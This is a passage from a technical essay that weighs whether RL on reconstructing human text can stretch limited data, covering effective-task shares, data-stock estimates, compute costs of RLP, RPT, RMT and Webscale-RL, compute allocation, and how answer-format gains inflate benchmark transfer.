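The comparison favors the new tasks because the 25% comes from a collection that training had already partly used up, while the 70% comes from tasks the model had never seen. Comparing the new tasks with ordinary RLVR tasks that were also new to the model would show how much of the difference comes from reconstruction.

The answer format also affects the count. Over 70% of the mathematics tasks were effective when the policy chose from nine options, but fewer than 17% were effective when it had to write the missing steps.

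Lucky guesses may account for some of the multiple-choice figure. If a policy picked one of nine options at random, a group of 16 rollouts, the number used to measure the mathematics tasks, would contain both right and wrong answers 85% of the time. These tasks would count as effective, although rewarding lucky guesses teaches no reasoning. The benchmark gains show that the model learned from Golden Goose, but not that all 450,000 tasks were useful.

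### Why the effective share falls

Training uses up the most informative tasks. A task with a success rate of 0.5 gives a signal almost every time, and the resulting updates raise the success rate. At 0.9, a group of eight attempts includes both successes and failures, and so gives a signal, 57% of the time. At 0.99, this falls to 8%. Tasks with a success rate near zero also rarely give a signal, so training on them directly achieves little. Over time, a fixed collection tends to separate into tasks the policy almost always solves and tasks it almost never solves.

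Skill gained on one task can carry over to another, so some hard tasks become effective as the policy improves. But only a quarter of the ProRL tasks were still effective, so the newly effective tasks probably did not make up for those that had become too easy.

A stronger policy has less to learn from the same collection. Lu and colleagues report that a 1.5-billion-parameter model kept improving on the ProRL data for over 2,000 steps, while Qwen3-4B-Instruct stopped after about 300. The larger model already averaged 68.2 on six mathematics tests before this training, and it gained only 3.4 points in 333 steps. On logic puzzles it started at 34.0 and gained 46.1 points, but then its progress largely stopped there too. Two models with different training histories are weak evidence for a general rule, but the formula predicts the same pattern whenever a policy starts out solving most of its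 tasks.

For reconstruction, a developer can make the tasks harder by hiding longer passages or adding more plausible options. This works only while the visible text still determines the answer. In the memoir from the previous section, a more capable policy would be no better at predicting that the mother asked for the salt. Such gaps will never become useful, even with stronger models. Only gaps that are hard because the policy cannot yet reason well enough to fill them can become effective later, and the counts by Lu and colleagues do not separate the two kinds.

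### The stock of human text

Interest in reconstruction comes partly from the limited supply of human text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that each year web text grows by about 3% while pretraining compute grows fourfold. Li and colleagues give this mismatch as their reason for looking beyond next-token prediction.

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) gives a widely cited estimate of the stock. It estimates that Google's index held about 250 billion pages, with an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text each, at about 4 bytes per token. These figures imply roughly 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that allowed for uncertainty in each figure gave a median of 510 trillion and a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

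They then adjusted the estimate for quality and repetition. Only 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text seemed good enough for training, but training on that text repeatedly could be as useful as having three to five times as much of it. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data*, a summary of the revised estimate, puts the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

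The largest known training sets in 2024 had 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and dataset sizes had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. From this, Villalobos and colleagues projected that a single training run would use the whole stock of human text between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) cites the projection as 2026, which is the early end of the range.

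Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that Common Crawl, the public web archive behind most open training sets, held 130 trillion tokens in over 250 billion pages. The more recent figures in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) are consistent with this, at over 300 billion pages and probably more than 100 trillion tokens. The archive grows by 3 to 5 billion pages a month, or 12% to 20% a year, which is faster than the 3% growth rate for web text. Some of the added pages may be new copies of old ones.

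Paying people to write more would barely help. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing full-time would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. They consider model-generated text more promising, but note that it has worked best in fields such as mathematics and programming, where outputs are easy to check. It is also uncertain whether reconstruction would work in fields where outputs are hard to check.

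### Repeating the same text

The allowance for repeated use came from Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), whose scaling law gives each further pass through a text less value than the one before, but never a negative value. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found that too much repetition makes a model worse. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to a billion parameters, and the simplest version of their law is

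$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{\big(U(1+R)\big)^{\beta}} + P\,R\,\frac{N}{U}$$

Here $L$ is the loss (the average prediction error) on unseen text, $N$ the number of parameters, $U$ the number of unique tokens and $R$ the number of repeat passes. The other symbols are constants fitted to the data. The third term falls with each repeat, as if the text were fresh. The last term rises because the model overfits, learning peculiarities of its training text that do not hold elsewhere. This penalty grows faster for larger models and smaller datasets.

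The law predicts better results from large models trained for few passes. With 500 million unique tokens and the same compute, a model with 2.2 billion parameters reached a perplexity of 17.73 after three passes, compared with 20.44 for a model with 700 million parameters after ten.

Other changes to training make repetition less harmful. In experiments by Lovelace and colleagues, strong weight decay, which continually shrinks a model's parameters towards zero, reduced the overfitting penalty by about 70%. Kim and colleagues combined strong weight decay with ensembles, which average the predictions of several independently trained models. They estimate that a standard recipe would need about five times as much text to match the best result their approach could reach with 200 million tokens and unlimited compute. A single small model trained to imitate an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the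 ensemble's benefit.

Baron and colleagues found that ensembles also allow loss to keep falling as compute grows. On 100 million tokens, an earlier recipe reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at a budget of $10^{19}$ FLOPs and then got worse. Their recipe reached 3.27 at the same budget and fell below 3.20 with ten times as much compute. These training sets are about a hundred thousand times smaller than the largest in use, so we can't tell from these results how many repeats a leading model could tolerate. Still, they give a developer with spare compute and no fresh text an alternative to reinforcement learning.

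### Whether RL can add anything to text already read

Reconstruction also reuses text. If a policy read a document in pretraining, hiding one of its sentences later supplies no new fact. Information theory states this limit exactly. Let $W$ be the state of the world, $X$ the corpus, and $Y$ anything that a program computes from $X$ alone, with or without random numbers. Then

$$I(W;Y) \leq I(W;X)$$

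where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The result is called the data processing inequality. For a policy that learns only from the corpus, it covers the chains of thought, the rewards and the trained model itself, so no amount of RL on the corpus can reveal more about the world than the corpus did. (If GPT-5 writes the tasks, the limit no longer applies, because GPT-5 adds information from its own training data.)

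An all-or-nothing reward also conveys little information, at most one bit per rollout. If a model gives each token of a 25-token sentence a probability of one in eight, the sentence carries 75 bits, and next-token training can use all of them.

But the inequality doesn't account for the work of drawing conclusions. In the derivation from the previous section, the height of the slope and the coefficient of friction determine the stopping distance, so stating that distance adds no information for an ideal reasoner. A model that can't reliably work it out can still improve with practice. Villalobos and colleagues mention AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of chess determine which moves are best, but a player who knows only the rules still has to learn how to find them. The rules also gave AlphaZero a perfect way to check its results, whereas a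 reconstruction can be checked only against the original text.

A model therefore learns different things from the same document in pretraining and in reconstruction. In pretraining, it can memorize the mother's request for salt, which reconstruction will almost never reward. Reconstruction can train it to infer the distance from the slope, even if it has read many such derivations without learning to do the calculation itself.

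RLPT provides some support for this, since it improved models, whereas continued pretraining on the same text made the same models worse. The text came from sources such as encyclopaedias and web pages, so the models had probably seen much of it before, but the experiment did not separate familiar documents from new ones.

### Inferring the thoughts behind a text

*Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (Ruan, Band and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether reasoning can extract more from a fixed amount of text. The researchers split mathematical web pages into passages of about eight sentences. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini read each passage with the text before it and wrote a "thought" containing the background knowledge and reasoning that might have led to the passage. TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, then trained on the passages and thoughts by ordinary next-token prediction.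 The thought came before its passage half the time and after it otherwise, so the model also learned to infer thoughts from text.

Most versions used 480 million tokens of original text, and every version had a training budget of 8 billion tokens. The tests were GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems:

| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Original text, repeated about 16 times | 5.74 | 5.76 |
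| 8 billion tokens of fresh text | 11.18 | 13.27 |
| Paraphrases | 11.06 | 12.43 |
| Paraphrases with reasoning added | 19.36 | 21.08 |
| Original text with inferred thoughts | 25.38 | 33.59 |

The text with thoughts did better than about 17 times as much fresh text. Some of this gain must have come from GPT-4o-mini, which wrote about 1.1 billion tokens of explanation and was far stronger than TinyLlama. But GPT-4o-mini also wrote the paraphrases with reasoning, which did six points worse on MATH, so keeping the thoughts separate from the passages they explain seems to have helped too.

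A further experiment removed most of the outside help. GPT-4o-mini supplied thoughts for only 240 million tokens, enough to teach TinyLlama the format. TinyLlama then wrote its own thoughts for another 1.92 billion tokens. For each passage $X$, it wrote four candidate thoughts, and the researchers chose one at random with weights

$$w = \frac{p(Z)\,p(X \mid Z)}{q(Z \mid X)}$$

where $Z$ is the thought, $p(Z)$ its probability before the model has seen the passage, $p(X \mid Z)$ the probability of the passage given the thought, and $q(Z \mid X)$ the probability of writing that thought after reading the passage. The weight discourages thoughts that simply copy the answer. Suppose the thought "The mass cancels" has $p(Z) = 0.02$, $p(X \mid Z) = 0.1$ and $q(Z \mid X) = 0.1$, so its weight is 0.02. A thought that repeats the passage might have the values 0.001, 0.9 and 0.3. Its weight is only 0.003,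 although it predicts the passage much better.

Ruan and colleagues trained a new copy of the model on the chosen thoughts, used it to write better ones, and repeated the process. MATH scores rose for three rounds, and for a fourth when the researchers fine-tuned each model on MATH problems before testing. The models also beat one trained on the same total number of tokens from the original text alone, but this comparison left out the compute used to write four thoughts for every passage. When the researchers gave the model only worked examples in its prompt, GSM8K scores fell over the rounds but stayed above those of models trained on raw text. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only a small model on mostly mathematical text.

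The experiments support the claim that reasoning can extract more from text a model already has. They give weaker support for using RL to do this, because TinyLlama could see each passage while writing its thoughts and learned by next-token prediction rather than RL. This method avoids the shortage of effective tasks, since even a passage that a policy could never predict yields a thought to train on.

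### What runs out first

If 10% to 40% of the 510 trillion tokens on the indexed web are usable, that leaves roughly 50 to 200 trillion. At 9 million sentences per billion tokens and one task per sentence, 100 trillion tokens would provide about 900 billion tasks. If one in a hundred were effective for a given policy, there would be 9 billion effective tasks, enough for about 17,000 runs the size of RLPT's main one. If only one in a million were effective, there would be 900,000, not enough for two such runs. Golden Goose and RLPT suggest that the true share is much closer to one in a hundred, at least for the small models they used.

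For models of that size, compute will therefore run out long before positions do. The supply is practically unlimited, since no developer could pay to use all of it, but a policy can learn only a limited amount from it. A strong policy needs passages that are hard to infer but still follow from the visible text, such as steps in difficult proofs and technical arguments. These are probably concentrated in textbooks, research papers and worked solutions, which make up a small part of the web. A developer training a leading model could run short of such passages while billions of easier sentences remain unused.

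## What it costs compared with ordinary pretraining

A large supply of tasks helps only a developer with enough compute to run the policy on them. Most of the compute used for reconstruction goes to generating rollouts and training on them. The fifth premise is that this compute brings a larger gain than the same amount would in ordinary pretraining.

### The price of one rewarded token

Let $N$ be the number of active parameters, those the model uses for each token. Processing one token takes about $2N$ FLOP, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how each parameter should change and takes about $4N$ more. Ordinary pretraining therefore takes about $6N$ FLOP per token.

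Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, extend this estimate to RL. The policy spends $2N$ to generate each token of a rollout and $6N$ to train on it afterwards, for a total of $8N$. (Some methods also run a reference copy of the model over each rollout, which adds $2N$. RLP does not.) If the policy writes $G$ rollouts of $L$ tokens for one hidden token, the cost relative to ordinary training on one token is

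$$\frac{8N \times G \times L}{6N} = \frac{4}{3}\,G L$$

RLP uses 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens for each rewarded token, so a rewarded token takes up to $\frac{4}{3} \times 16 \times 2{,}048$, or about 44,000, times as much compute as an ordinary pretraining token. This ratio doesn't depend on the size of the model.

This figure assumes that every thought reaches the limit, but real thoughts are usually shorter. It also leaves out some computation, such as reading the text before the hidden token, running RLP's baseline network, and the extra attention computation for long texts. In RLP's 170-million-token runs, the average document had about 1,660 tokens, so a randomly chosen token had about 830 tokens before it. If the thoughts averaged 1,200 tokens, reading this preceding text would take roughly as much computation as the shorter thoughts saved.

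FLOP counts also leave out a difference in speed. A model can process a whole document in parallel during training, but it has to generate a thought one token at a time, which usually uses the hardware less efficiently. Hatamizadeh and colleagues timed both kinds of training on 32 GPUs. A step on 512 documents took 5.5 seconds with supervised fine-tuning and 12.5 seconds with RLP, which they describe as about 2.25 times slower. But fine-tuning learns from nearly every token in a document, while RLP gives a reward for only one. If the documents averaged 2,000 tokens, fine-tuning would have learned from about 4,500 times as many tokens per second.

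### What a large budget buys

Suppose a developer has $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP to train a model with 100 billion active parameters. Ordinary pretraining takes $6 \times 10^{11}$ FLOP per token, so the developer could train on about 830 trillion tokens. RLP at its full settings takes $2.6 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP per rewarded token, so the same compute would cover about 19 billion. If each reward went to a sentence instead of a token, the developer could reward about 2% of the roughly 900 billion sentences that RLPT's filters would keep from 100 trillion tokens of text.

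A shortage of text doesn't by itself force a developer to turn to RL, because the developer could spend the same compute on pretraining a larger model. Keeping the model the same size would require 830 trillion tokens, nearly three times Epoch AI's central estimate of the effective stock of human text. Under the Chinchilla rule, a standard guide to dividing compute between model size and data that calls for about 20 tokens per parameter, the same budget would train a model with 2 trillion parameters on 41 trillion tokens. The larger model would be more expensive to use, however.

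The methods reward so few positions because each one takes so much compute. Rewarding all 170 million tokens in one of RLP's shorter runs, instead of one per document, would have taken as much compute as ordinary training on about 7 trillion tokens, roughly a fifth of the text on which the small Qwen model was originally trained.

RPT saves compute by selecting uncertain tokens, and RLPT saves it by hiding sentences, which spreads the compute for each reward over more text. With 16 thoughts of 2,048 tokens each, a hidden sentence of 25 tokens would take about 1,750 times as much compute per token as ordinary pretraining. Running the judge model would add to this.

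### RLP at equal compute

A high price per reward can still be worth paying if each reward teaches enough. Hatamizadeh and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-1.7B-Base with a collection of mixed reasoning questions. They gave one copy of the model RLP on 170 million tokens, and two other copies continued pretraining on 170 million and 6 billion tokens. The larger amount was meant to match RLP's compute:

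| Training | Tokens of text | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.19 |
| Continued pretraining | 170 million | 35.01 |
| Continued pretraining | 6 billion | 38.04 |
| RLP | 170 million | 43.36 |

RLP led by 5.3 points at roughly equal compute, although it rewarded only about 102,000 tokens. The appendix gives a lead of 7.76 points, but it mistakenly uses the 35.60 score of a different baseline, which had trained on a billion tokens of general text.

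The compute estimate in the appendix is

$$T_{\text{flop}} = (n \times l_{\text{seq}} \times b \times s) + T_{\text{inp}}$$

where $n$ is the number of thoughts per document, $l_{\text{seq}}$ the sequence length, $b$ the number of documents in a step, $s$ the number of steps, and $T_{\text{inp}}$ the number of tokens in the documents. With 16 thoughts, 512 documents and 200 steps, the total comes to about 6 billion if each sequence contains an average document and a full-length thought.

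This formula counts each rollout token as one training token, at $6N$, and omits the $2N$ of compute for generating it. Including generation would raise the budget by up to a third. But the formula also counts every thought at full length and seems to count the whole document, although the policy reads only the part before the hidden token. These overestimates partly offset the omission. Giving the baseline a third more text would probably have improved its score little, since a 35-fold increase had added only 3.0 points. At the same gain per doubling, another third would add about 0.2 points.

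The training settings raise more doubt about the baseline. Continued pretraining used batches of 6 million tokens, so the shorter run made only about 28 updates and the longer one about 1,000. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was at most $10^{-6}$. Cen and colleagues used a rate ten times as high for continued pretraining in their own experiments. A higher rate might have made the baseline stronger or done more damage to what the model had already learned.

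The test also stopped before post-training. In the main experiment, post-training roughly halved RLP's lead over continued pretraining. The test used reasoning questions, while the proposal depends on ordinary text. With a billion tokens of general pretraining data, RLP scored 40.90 and continued pretraining 35.60, but RLP used roughly 35 times as much compute in that comparison.

The experiment with the larger Nemotron model provides better evidence for RLP. The baseline received 200 billion more tokens of ordinary pretraining than the RLP version, which instead trained on 250 million tokens with RLP. By the appendix's accounting, those 250 million took about as much compute as 9 billion ordinary tokens, less than a twentieth of the baseline's extra training. RLP was still 2.8 points ahead after post-training. However, the 200 billion tokens were only the last 1% of a 20-trillion-token run,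 when more text of the same kind adds little. RL is most likely to be worth its compute at that point, so the result is little evidence of how well it would replace a large share of pretraining.

### The claim of a hundred times fewer tokens

Cen and colleagues claim that Webscale-RL, which turns documents into questions with short answers, can match continued pretraining "with up to 100× fewer tokens". The claim comes from MMLU-Pro, where RL on about 10 million tokens did about as well as continued pretraining on a billion. For RL, they counted the tokens in the documents from which GPT-4.1 wrote the questions, because the questions are much shorter than the documents and both methods draw on the same source text.

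The measure shows how much text each method needs, but it leaves out most of the compute for RL. The pipeline produced 1.2 million questions from about a million documents. If the documents averaged 1,000 tokens, 10 million tokens would yield about 12,000 questions. For each question, the policy wrote 16 rollouts of up to 2,560 tokens:

$$12{,}000 \times 16 \times 2{,}560 \approx 490 \text{ million tokens}$$

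At $8N$ per token, this takes as much compute as ordinary training on about 650 million tokens. If every rollout reached the limit, the hundredfold saving in text would therefore come with only about a 1.5-fold saving in compute. If rollouts averaged 500 tokens, the compute saving would be about eightfold.

These estimates cover only the policy and leave out both the GPT-4.1 models that prepared the questions and the judge model, which would have marked 192,000 answers for 12,000 questions. Cen and colleagues acknowledge the judge adds a substantial cost and call it a bottleneck for larger runs.

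The factor of 100 also depends on how little the baseline learned. Continued pretraining raised the MMLU-Pro score by only about two points, so RL needed just that gain to match it with a tiny fraction of the text. The result supports the narrower claim that RL can get more benchmark improvement from a small collection of documents. This would be useful to a developer with compute but little text, such as a company with a limited archive in a specialist field.

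### Fewer and shorter thoughts

The simplest way to reduce the compute is to generate fewer thoughts. When Hatamizadeh and colleagues reduced the number per token from 16 to 4, the small model kept about 90% of its gain from training. Its average score was 34.03 before training, 42.17 with 16 thoughts, and 41.38 with 4. Using 32 thoughts gave no improvement over 16. Halving the length limit from 2,048 to 1,024 tokens did more harm, lowering the score to 38.89, while doubling it to 4,096 added only 0.04 points.

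Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Mid-Training*, tried to make RPT cheaper by teaching the policy to think more briefly. Their method, RMT, belongs to mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training. The prompt tells the policy how many tokens to use for its reasoning, and this budget shrinks during training:

$$B_t = \max\left(B_{\min}, \left\lfloor B_0\, \gamma^{\,t/T} \right\rfloor\right)$$

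Here $t$ is the current step and $T$ is the total number of steps. The budget starts at $B_0 = 800$ tokens and, with $\gamma = 0.2$, ends at 160. The policy receives a reward for length in addition to the reward for a correct prediction. The length reward is highest when the thought uses exactly $B_t$ tokens and falls to zero when it uses none or more than $2B_t$. A policy that followed the budget would average about 400 tokens per thought over the run.

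RMT also starts RL mostly on easy and medium tokens, as measured by entropy, and moves towards hard ones later in training. Alongside RL, it applies ordinary next-token training to all the tokens that RL does not use, so it no longer wastes most of the text.

After training, thoughts averaged 188 tokens with RMT, compared with 872 for RPT. In one example, the text describes the probability that no student has to pass another to leave a row, and breaks off after "is the". The RPT policy wrote 1,376 tokens and guessed "same", while an RMT policy wrote 165 and correctly predicted "probability". The formula from earlier in this section gives these approximate prices, without the cost of reading the document:

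| Setting | Thoughts | Tokens per thought | Price in ordinary tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLP, at the length limit | 16 | 2,048 | 44,000 |
| RLP with fewer thoughts, at the limit | 4 | 2,048 | 11,000 |
| RPT, length after training | 8 | 872 | 9,300 |
| RMT, average budget during training | 8 | 400 | 4,300 |
| RMT, length after training | 8 | 188 | 2,000 |

Despite its brevity, RMT was more accurate than RPT. Starting from the same model, RMT predicted 46.87% of the test tokens correctly and RPT 35.85%. The 64.91% improvement reported in the abstract compares RMT on a stronger model, Qwen3-14B, with RPT on the weaker one. Without ordinary next-token training, RMT's accuracy fell to 33.84%, slightly below RPT's. Removing the changes to RL had a smaller effect. Accuracy fell to 40.24% without the shrinking budget and to 43.22% without the gradual move from easy to hard tokens.

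Tian and colleagues then trained the models with RLVR on 4,096 mathematics problems and tested them on 600 others. The original model reached 51.00%, the RPT model 48.50% and the RMT model 54.67%. RMT's 3.7-point lead over the original model is not much larger than the uncertainty from testing on 600 problems. With Qwen3-14B, RMT's lead was ten points, 64.33% to 54.17%. Some of this may come from the 4,096-token limit on each answer, since a model that has learned to be brief is less likely to reach it. All the mid-training text came from the same collection of competition problems that RPT had used, so the experiment does not show how short a thought can be on general text.

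### One bit per rollout

Another objection concerns how little the policy learns from each reward. If a rollout succeeds with probability $p$, an all-or-nothing reward carries on average

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. The maximum is one bit, at $p = 0.5$. With a success rate of 0.2, about the highest that RLPT's policies reached on average, a reward carries 0.72 bits, and at 0.01 it carries only 0.08.

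A rollout of 2,048 tokens takes about $16{,}000N$ FLOP and yields at most one bit. Pretraining on an ordinary token takes $6N$ FLOP. If the model's uncertainty averages 2.5 bits per token, next-token training takes $2.4N$ FLOP per bit, almost 7,000 times less compute. Longer thoughts widen the gap because the policy generates more tokens for the same bit.

The objection is even stronger for reconstruction than for tasks with a checker, because a reconstruction reward only compares an answer with text that next-token training can use directly. A checker can provide information that the policy's training text doesn't contain, such as whether a new program runs.

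One reply is that the one-bit limit applies only to all-or-nothing rewards. If the policy puts eight paragraphs back in order and gets credit for each one it places correctly, it can get eight different scores (exactly seven correct is impossible), so the reward can carry up to three bits. RLP's reward can take any value, and 16 thoughts can be ranked in about 20 trillion ways, so a ranking can carry up to about 44 bits. Most of this information comes from the policy's own probabilities rather than from the hidden token, but the policy can still learn from it which of its thoughts worked better.

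More importantly, some bits are more useful than others. Much of the information in a text concerns names, dates and wording, while a reward concerns the policy's own behavior. A few bits of reward can be enough to select a good strategy from several that the model already has, since choosing one of a thousand takes only ten bits.

RLP scored higher than the baseline at equal compute, which supports this reply. At 2.5 bits each, RLP's roughly 102,000 rewarded tokens contained about 256,000 bits, or 32 kilobytes, while the baseline's 6 billion tokens contained about 15 billion bits. Counting bits therefore does not predict benchmark scores. But 32 kilobytes can't hold much new knowledge, so the gain must have come mostly from better use of what the model had already learned. This fits the evidence that RLP taught the model to reason and to answer in a usable form. If RL mainly selects habits,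 more of it should help less once the model has acquired the good ones, and a developer would still need ordinary pretraining to add knowledge.

### How to divide compute between pretraining and RL

A mixture of pretraining and RL is probably the best use of a budget, so the practical question is how much RL to include and when. Shen and colleagues measured this in chess, where models small enough for many experiments can still play reasonably well. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, then fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. During RL, the models solved chess puzzles and earned a reward only if every move was correct.

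Across 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, the share of puzzles solved on the first attempt followed this law:

$$R(C_{\text{RL}}, N, T) = f(L_{\text{pt}}) + g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

$C_{\text{RL}}$ is the compute spent on RL, $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference amount, $T$ is the number of pretraining tokens, and $L_{\text{pt}}$ is the loss after pretraining. $f$ is the score at the reference amount, and $g$ is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. Models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of RL, and models pretrained on more tokens improved faster during RL. Because the score rises with the logarithm of compute, each further gain of size $g$ takes ten times as much compute as the last.

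For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share of compute for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. Shen and colleagues used the fitted law to estimate a best share of about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model and 28% for a 680-million-parameter model. Ordinary pretraining had to come first because RL starting from a weak model gained too little to make up for the lost pretraining.

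The best use of compute also depends on the goal. When a model had 16 attempts at each puzzle and needed only one success, RL helped the larger models little, and more pretraining was often the better choice. On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes moved correct moves with a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also made wrong moves more likely.

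Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a billion-parameter model on mathematical text. But the chess law covers budgets only up to $10^{21}$ FLOP, and the budget in the earlier example is 500,000 times that limit, so the 28% share can't be used to estimate what a leading laboratory should spend.

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested how early in pretraining RL can begin. They pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, saved checkpoints along the way, and trained each one with RL on math problems. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to 18%. From 10 billion tokens on, RL alone did about as well as supervised fine-tuning followed by RL, even though the model saw no worked solutions during RL. Some runs from the earliest checkpoints failed to improve, and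 the reported scores for those checkpoints come from the runs that worked.

RL alone was less effective on harder competition problems. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical and reasoning text to pretraining increased the gain from RL much more than enlarging the model to 4 billion parameters did. RL left scores on six general benchmarks almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them by 4 to 8 points. The study does not show whether early RL is an efficient use of compute, because the researchers trained every model until it stopped improving instead of giving each method the same compute.

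Neither the chess study nor Bansal and colleagues' experiments used reconstruction tasks. The chess puzzles had a single best line of play and the mathematics problems had known final answers, so the rewards did not penalize valid alternative continuations. The experiments also kept the pretraining text separate from the RL tasks, so they do not show whether reusing a document for RL helps more than fresh text, a larger model or another ordinary pass. With noisier rewards and fewer effective tasks, the best share for reconstruction could be well below that for chess.

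Hatamizadeh and colleagues tried RLP on an early copy of the Nemotron model, after 4 trillion of its 20 trillion training tokens. RLP on a billion tokens, which took roughly as much compute as ordinary training on 35 billion, raised the overall average from 12.05 to 24.08. Mathematics improved from 21.93 to 50.14, but MMLU reached only 13.10, still far below chance. The baseline was the copy before RLP, so the comparison doesn't show how much another 35 billion tokens of ordinary pretraining would have helped. Even so, RLP used less than 1% of the compute already used to train the model, little enough that early reconstruction could be tested properly.

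## Whether the gains reach work without a checker

The compute comparisons in the last section measured success by exam scores. Exams are convenient because a program can mark them, but reconstruction was meant to help with work that no program can mark. The fourth premise, that the skill carries over to other work, therefore needs to be tested on work that people have to judge.

### Three distances of transfer

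Transfer is improvement on tasks that the policy did not train on. It can cover three distances:

- Near transfer reaches new exam questions in the same field as the training text, as when a policy trains on competition mathematics and solves new competition problems.
- Cross-field transfer reaches exam questions in other fields, such as chemistry or economics.
- Open-ended transfer reaches work such as writing a story, planning research or giving advice, where many different answers can be good and no answer key lists them.

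The weak conclusion, that reconstruction is a useful extra training stage, needs only near or cross-field transfer. The strong conclusion, that RL no longer needs checkers, needs open-ended transfer. The main experiments tested the following:

| Method | Near transfer | Cross-field transfer | Open-ended transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPT | Held-out competition text | SuperGPQA, MMLU-Pro | None |
| RLP, on mathematical text | MATH-500, GSM8K, AMC23 | MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GPQA | None |
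| RLPT | Mathematics tests, MMLU-Pro, GPQA | Few, if any | None |
| Golden Goose | Mathematics, programming, science and cybersecurity tests | Logic puzzles, following instructions | None |
| Document reconstruction | RULER, LongBench v2 | None | None |
| Webscale-RL | MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench, MATH500 | Few, if any | None |

Near transfer is hard to separate from cross-field transfer for RLPT and Webscale-RL, because web pages touch on almost every exam subject. The open-ended column is clearer. The closest test to it is Golden Goose's measure of instruction following, on which the run with the new tasks scored only 0.15 points higher than the run without them.

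### RLP's results by corpus

The best evidence for breadth comes from Hatamizadeh and colleagues, who trained separate copies of Qwen3-1.7B-Base with RLP on different kinds of text. Each of the first six collections below supplied 170 million tokens. The last two rows come from a further test, which split the mixed questions by subject:

| Training text | Mathematics | Science, greedy answers | Science, sampled answers | Average |
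|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.96 | 34.50 | 32.11 | 34.19 |
| Web crawl | 48.87 | 40.75 | 36.77 | 42.13 |
| Academic papers | 47.68 | 40.59 | 36.87 | 41.71 |
| Mathematics textbooks | 48.07 | 40.46 | 36.32 | 41.62 |
| Competition problems (OmniMATH) | 46.48 | 40.27 | 37.54 | 41.43 |
| Worked reasoning (OpenThoughts) | 47.64 | 40.84 | 35.88 | 41.45 |
| Mixed reasoning questions | 49.76 | 42.54 | 37.78 | 43.36 |
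| Mathematics questions only | 48.23 | 41.64 | 36.77 | 42.21 |
| Science questions only | 49.17 | 39.65 | 38.26 | 42.36 |

The gains range from 7.2 to 9.2 points, and the subject of the text barely affected where they appeared. Mathematics textbooks raised the greedy science score by 6.0 points, and academic papers raised it by 6.1. Science questions improved mathematics scores slightly more than mathematics questions did. On average across the two kinds of science score, the model did about as well after training on mathematics alone as after training on science alone. These figures don't show that training on one subject weakens generalization to the other, as Hatamizadeh and colleagues write.

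This is transfer across fields, but it could as easily come from general exam habits, such as finishing within the limit and stating the answer clearly, as from general reasoning skill.

An experiment with shorter thoughts shows how strongly such habits carry over. When Hatamizadeh and colleagues limited thoughts to 64 tokens, the small model's score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fell from 54.16 to 2.84. The model had more likely stopped writing out the steps it needed than forgotten that much arithmetic. If a habit learned from predicting tokens can lower a score this much, another can raise it without improving the underlying skill.

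### Better answers or better-placed answers

Most benchmarks mark a model's response with a small program called an extractor, which searches the text for the final answer and compares it with the key. An answer in an unexpected place counts as wrong even if it is correct. Lyu (2026) measured how much this matters for models trained with ordinary RLVR on mathematics in *Same Answer, New Box*.

In one example, Qwen2.5-7B ends its solution with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." After RLVR, the model gives the same answer but puts the letter B in a box, the format that mathematical training rewards. An extractor that reads only boxes marks the first answer wrong and the second one right. On 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, the measured gain from RLVR was 30.6 points with that extractor. Lyu then wrote an extractor that accepts any clearly stated answer, boxed or not,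 and the gain measured on the same outputs was 9.8 points.

Lyu calls the difference the format gain and expresses it as a share of the reported gain:

$$\text{format share} = \frac{g_{\text{reported}} - g_{\text{fixed}}}{g_{\text{reported}}}$$

Here $g_{\text{reported}}$ is the gain measured with an extractor from public code, and $g_{\text{fixed}}$ is the gain measured with Lyu's extractor. Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, these gains averaged 22.5 and 4.0 points respectively, so the format share was 82%. The share was 77% when language models replaced Lyu's extractor and read the full responses. It was still 79% when the prompt included an explicit instruction to put the answer in a box.

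On free-form mathematics problems, both the original and the trained models put nearly all their answers in boxes, so there was almost no format gain with extractors that look for boxes. The problem therefore affected the multiple-choice tests in other fields, including MMLU and MMLU-Pro, which are also the main evidence for cross-field transfer in reconstruction. But for a pair of 32-billion-parameter models trained with a different recipe, almost none of the reported gain was format gain.

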